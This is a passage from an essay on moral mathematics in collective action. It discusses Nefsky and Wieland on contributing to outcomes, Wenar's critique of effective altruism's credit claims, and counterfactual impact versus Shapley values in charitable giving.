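Nefsky argues that even if there were such a reason, it would not favour the right acts. A donor could satisfy it by pouring a single drop into the cart and keeping the rest of the pint. A rescuer could satisfy it by leaving a hat on the platform, but if every rescuer did only that, the miners would drown.

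Nefsky concludes that a reason to contribute must come from the act's influence on the outcome, though fairness and other considerations can add to it. She thinks an act can have this influence without making a difference. On her earlier proposal, as Wieland summarises it, you have a reason to help if your act could be part of what brings about a good outcome and that outcome might still not come about for lack of help. Five people who don't know who else is coming therefore all have a reason to go to the mine. Once four are in position and the rescue is certain, the fifth no longer has a reason to go. The proposal agrees with (C13) on this and has the same difficulty if all five are certain from the start that the others will go.

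Wieland has since revised his view and now holds that the reason not to join a harmful group grows stronger as the harm becomes more likely, because joining shows more indifference to the victims. Nefsky objects that this makes the reason strongest when the harm is already inevitable. A matching rule for benefits would be perverse on the platform, where the person needed least would have the strongest reason to climb up. Wieland says it is unclear whether his account extends to benefits. But for a gunman whose victim is certain to die anyway, his account gives the verdict most people want.

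Nefsky distinguishes the question of why people should contribute when the outcome is still open from the gunman problem, which is why nobody should help to cause a death that will happen regardless. If she is right, the weak point of (C7) is the word "similarly", which Parfit uses to move from harms to benefits. No single gunman or rescuer changes the outcome, but a second gunman should hold his fire even if the victim is doomed, while a fifth rescuer who can see four people on the platform may as well stay where he is.

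## A donated bed net: counterfactual impact in effective altruism

Someone who pays for a mosquito net that saves a child from malaria is one member of a large group, which includes the people who invented the net, shipped it and hung it over the bed. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar drew attention to these other people in "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", an essay in *WIRED* in March 2024. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then does it. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, counts the essay as one of two "mighty takedowns" of the movement that appeared around the sentencing of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had been one of its best-known donors.

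Wenar was responding to William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, who holds that a few thousand dollars can save a life. Wenar imagines that the person saved is a young Malawian boy and asks the donor, "Do you really deserve all the credit for 'saving his life'?" He suggests that the people who developed bed nets also made a difference, and that the boy's mother did too by trusting the aid workers and using the net, which not all parents do. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* quotes this passage and accuses Wenar of Parfit's first mistake, the Share-of-the-Total View.

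### Credit or advice?

The post adds a new counterexample to the share-of-the-total view. Suppose you pay $100 to have life-saving medicine delivered. If people who work together split the credit, you would do twice as much good by hiring a robot as by hiring a person, because a robot takes no share.

This is a good objection to dividing benefits when you are deciding what to do. But as a reader pointed out beneath the post, Wenar is asking who deserves credit for a life already saved. In the passage, he doesn't tell donors to count a fraction of a life when they choose between charities, or say that the fractions should be equal. A donor could agree with him, credit the mother and the inventors, and still give exactly as before.

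Read this way, though, Wenar's question is a weak objection to MacAskill. "My donation saved a life" means that a child is alive who would otherwise have died, and the mother can truthfully say the same about her decision to use the net. The question bears on how much good donations do only if we have to discount the donor's contribution because other people contributed too, and discounting it for that reason would be the first mistake Parfit identifies.

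The mother's choice matters to a donor because it affects the cost of saving a life. Suppose a charity would save one life for every $4,500 if all families used their nets, but a quarter of them don't. The real cost is then $6,000 per life, and donors should use that figure. It accounts for the unused nets without giving the mother a share of the benefit from the others.

### What would have happened anyway

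Effective altruists usually measure what someone achieves by counterfactual impact, which is the value of what happens if the person acts minus the value of what would have happened if they had not. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an article by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, shows why this matters with the example of Scared Straight, an American government programme for children. Those who went through it committed less crime afterwards, but crime fell faster in a control group, which means that the programme increased crime. The charity thinks the main lesson is to work on neglected problems, since in a crowded field someone else would probably have done the same work soon afterwards.

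The same reasoning applies to jobs. A surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations may not have saved a hundred lives, because the hospital would otherwise have hired someone else to perform them. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the charity 80,000 Hours conceded that it had sometimes oversimplified this point by suggesting that you could just compare yourself with whoever would have taken the job instead, so that your direct impact was typically near zero. It had also used this claim as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs.

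The simple comparison leaves out what happens to the other candidate. If she becomes a surgeon at another hospital, she may displace a third person, who may displace a fourth. If the chain ends with a post that would have stayed empty, your decision gives the world an extra surgeon. Someone who defends taking a harmful job by saying that another person would have done the same harm is in much the same position as Parfit's gunman who knows that the other gunman will shoot.

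Donors can replace one another too. In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere (2019) discusses an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1m on distributing bed nets. Without AMF, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets. With AMF funding the nets, the department spends that money on something half as valuable. The world gets $1m worth of nets plus the equivalent of $250,000, instead of $500,000 worth of nets, so AMF's counterfactual impact is $750,000. AMF's impact can also exceed what it spends. If its $1m attracts another $400,000 from a foundation that would otherwise have spent it half as well, AMF's impact is $1.2m.

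### Three parties to one donation

Suppose Victoria hears about effective altruism from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. She then gives $1m to charities that Animal Charity Evaluators recommends. If either organisation had not existed, she would have given the money to a charity that achieves nothing. The donation depended on Victoria and both organisations, so each of the three has a counterfactual impact of $1m. Adding these figures together is a mistake, as it was with the credits of the four rescuers. If none of the three had acted, effective charities would have received $1m less, not $3m less.

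The figures can still lead to waste if each party uses its own figure to decide what to spend. Suppose each has to spend $0.5m to bring the donation about, in addition to the gift itself. One organisation pays for outreach, the other for research, and Victoria pays to wind up the business the money comes from. Each can report that it spent $0.5m to produce $1m, but together they spent $1.5m to move $1m. If they would otherwise have given the $1.5m to the same charities, those charities are $0.5m worse off.

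The reply is that each calculation is correct, but only as a guide to what one party should do given how the others will respond. If the two organisations have already spent their money and can't get it back, Victoria should go ahead, because her $0.5m secures a $1m gift. But if they haven't spent anything and would drop out if she did, going ahead would spend $1.5m to secure $1m, so she should call it off. A funder who could pay for all three should likewise compare the total cost with the gift.

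If all three must decide without knowing what the others will do, they face a coordination problem like that of the four rescuers who could each save fifty people alone.

In practice, few organisations are strictly necessary. Victoria might have discovered Animal Charity Evaluators a year later through a friend, in which case Giving What We Can only brought her donation forward by a year, which is worth much less than $1m. Estimates that allow for this are less likely to add up to far more than the total.

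### The case for Shapley values

Sempere thinks effective altruists should use a different measure, the Shapley value from game theory. If the members of a group joined one at a time, each would add something to what the people already there could achieve. A member's Shapley value is the average of what he or she would add over every order in which the members could join.

This is the only rule with all four of these properties. The members' values always add up to the total. Members who would add the same amount to every possible group get the same value, and a member who would add nothing to any group gets nothing. If a project has two parts, a member's value for the whole is the sum of their values for the parts.

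In Sempere's version of the bed-net case, saving a life requires four parties: AMF, the charity evaluator GiveWell, the philosopher Peter Singer, who popularises such charities, and a donor with $5,000. The donor's counterfactual impact is one life, which puts the cost of saving a life at $5,000, but the donor's Shapley value is a quarter of a life, which puts it at $20,000. The $20,000 figure is right if all four parties must spend $5,000 again for each further life. But Singer has already written his books and GiveWell has already done much of its research, so the next donor may well save a whole life for $5,000.

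Shapley values also assign each person a share of the outcome when no individual's act made a difference. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and if either had never lived, the other would still have invented it. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of half the total. By the same method, each of Parfit's two gunmen is responsible for half a death.

Another of Sempere's examples returns to jobs. If seven equally good people apply for a job that will produce 100 units of value, no single applicant makes a difference. The employer's Shapley value is 87.5 and each applicant's is about 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the figures for six applicants.)

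Sempere recommends using Shapley values to make decisions as well as to assign credit. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. If both give to a joint project, it produces 15 units of value, but each could instead fund a separate project worth 10. If they both choose the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, which is more than 10, yet the separate projects would have produced 20 in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so if both tried to maximise their Shapley values, they would choose the separate projects.

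Sempere makes the stronger claim that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together use their money as well as possible. But Alice and Bob are a favourable example for this claim, because they have equally good alternatives and both are still free to choose. Maximising counterfactual impact doesn't commit them to the joint project either, since if Alice expects Bob to fund a separate project, she will fund a separate one too.

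### The two rescues recalculated

Sempere does not apply Shapley values to Parfit's rescues, but we can. We first count only the lives people save by standing on the platform. With five people in the First Rescue Mission, whoever arrives fourth adds a hundred lives and the others add none. Each person comes fourth in a fifth of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 20. In the Second Rescue Mission, the last of the four adds a hundred lives, and each person comes last in a quarter of the orders, so each has a value of 25. These are Parfit's shares, and comparing them with the ten or fifty people you could save elsewhere leads to the same bad choices.

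A defender of Shapley values could object that this ignores your alternative. So suppose instead that every possible group does the best it can with the people it has, which may mean sending you elsewhere. What you add then depends on how many of the others have joined before you:

| Others who joined before you | First mission: lives you add | Second mission: lives you add |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
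| One | 10 | 50 |
| Two | 10 | 50 |
| Three | 100 | 100 |
| Four | 10 | – |
| Average (your Shapley value) | **28** | **62.5** |

The First Mission involves you and four others, including the fifth person who could take your place. If fewer than three have joined before you, the group can't work the lift even with you, so you save the ten. If three have joined, they need you to save the hundred miners. If all four have joined, they can save the miners without you, so you save the ten and raise the total from 100 to 110. You are equally likely to be in any of the five positions, so your Shapley value is (10 + 10 + 10 + 100 + 10)/5 = 28. The other four share the remaining 82 lives, at 20.5 each.

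In the Second Mission there are only three others. If all three have joined before you, you make the mission possible and add a hundred lives. Otherwise, the best the group can do when you arrive is send you to save the fifty. Your Shapley value is (50 + 50 + 50 + 100)/4 = 62.5, and the other three have 12.5 each.

These figures can't help us decide what to do, because we have to know the best plan before we can calculate them. We get 28 out of 110 only after working out that you should save the ten while the others work the lift, and (C6) requires no further calculation after that.

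The figures also seem a strange way to divide praise or thanks. In the Second Mission, all four rescuers do the same work, but you get five times as much credit as each of the others because you could have saved fifty people elsewhere. That might be a fair way to divide a payment, since you could have achieved the most without the others.

### Redundant work and settled choices

The fifth person on the platform has a Shapley value of 20 for adding nothing, so someone who tries to maximise it may do redundant work. This can also happen when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose three teams could each try to develop a vaccine worth 100 units. Each attempt costs 20 and has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, and a second successful vaccine is worth nothing extra. The expected gains, after costs, are:

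- one team: 50 − 20 = 30
- two teams: 75 − 40 = 35
- three teams: 87.5 − 60 = 27.5

It is best for two teams to try. But if all three try, each has a Shapley value of 87.5/3, or about 29, which is more than its cost of 20. Each would therefore judge its attempt worthwhile, although the third team adds only 12.5.

Some effective altruists have referred Sempere to Parfit's chapter for another objection, that Shapley values are misleading when other people have already chosen. If Bob has already given $1,000 to the joint project, Alice can produce 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. Her Shapley values for these options are 7.5 and 10, so comparing them would lead her to choose the worse one. Victoria could make the same mistake, because her Shapley value for the donation is a third of $1m, less than the $0.5m she must spend. That is a good reason for all three parties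 to abandon the plan at the start, but it doesn't give her a good reason to withdraw once the other two have paid.

We can repair the rule by treating settled choices as part of the circumstances and calculating Shapley values only for people who have not yet decided. Alice is then the only member of the group, and her Shapley value for completing the project is 15, the same as her counterfactual impact. The repaired rule gives the right answer here because it agrees with (C6).

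Some effective altruists respond that other people's choices are rarely settled when a large funder decides what to give. Governments and foundations see what the funder does and adjust their budgets the following year. The funder therefore has reason to predict their reactions, which a proper comparison of outcomes already includes. But this doesn't show that anyone should divide the benefit among the funders.

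Shapley values also depend on what we count as a single member. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 30 per cent of its ten million people, and a charity raises this to 35 per cent by spending $100,000 on reminders. If the government counts as one member, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at 40 cents each. If we count ten government bodies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each. The reminders had the same effect in both cases, so a donor comparing this charity with another shouldn't need to know how many departments the government has.

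### Benefits that come in jumps

Counterfactual impact is hard to measure in practice because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) criticise a common way of estimating it, which they call "myopic marginalism". Evaluators work out how much good a charity's past donations did per dollar and assume that the next dollar will do about as much. This assumption is reasonable for bed nets, because one more net does roughly as much good as the one before, but it fails when benefits increase in jumps.

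Côté and Steuwer imagine a farmer whose field is littered with rocks that take two people to lift. The first worker moves nothing. If the farmer infers that the next worker will move nothing either, she will never hire anyone.

They think charities that fight oppressive customs face this problem. Where men refuse to marry women who have not undergone genital mutilation, and women have few prospects outside marriage, a family that gives up the practice alone puts its daughter at a disadvantage. Every family would be better off if they all gave it up together, and once enough of them stop, the rest have no reason to continue. Footbinding lasted for a thousand years in China, then ended within a generation after a large enough minority had abandoned it. Until a campaign reaches that point, donations to it may have almost no effect.

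Côté and Steuwer say that Shapley values could in principle solve the problem, since they depend on what groups of different sizes would achieve. The farmer can calculate them because she knows that each lump needs two workers, but a campaigner doesn't know how many families must stop before the others follow. There may be few past cases to learn from, and the number may vary from place to place. A water-treatment plant also does no good until it is complete, but it is easier to assess because engineers can estimate the cost of building it.

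Calculating expected benefit, as Parfit recommends, doesn't require knowing the exact threshold. Suppose a district has a thousand families, and the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to a thousand. The first family to stop has a one in a thousand chance of reaching it. If five hundred families have stopped without effect, the next has a one in five hundred chance. An evaluator who looked only at past returns would see five hundred failures and expect another, although the chance of success has doubled. But this result depends on every threshold being equally likely. Someone sure that the threshold was above nine hundred would say that the next family had no chance of reaching it.

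One response is to give only to charities whose effects we can measure. Côté and Steuwer accept that a donor may reasonably prefer a well-established benefit to a very uncertain one, but they deny that rationality requires this. If donors always choose the well-established benefit, they will keep funding health and income and neglect liberty and justice.

Côté and Steuwer conclude that donors may support either the charities that evaluators recommend or organisations such as Girls Not Brides, which campaigns against child marriage. This doesn't make every charity an equally good choice. Donors can still ask whether an organisation is well run and has a plausible plan, and Côté and Steuwer accept that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others.
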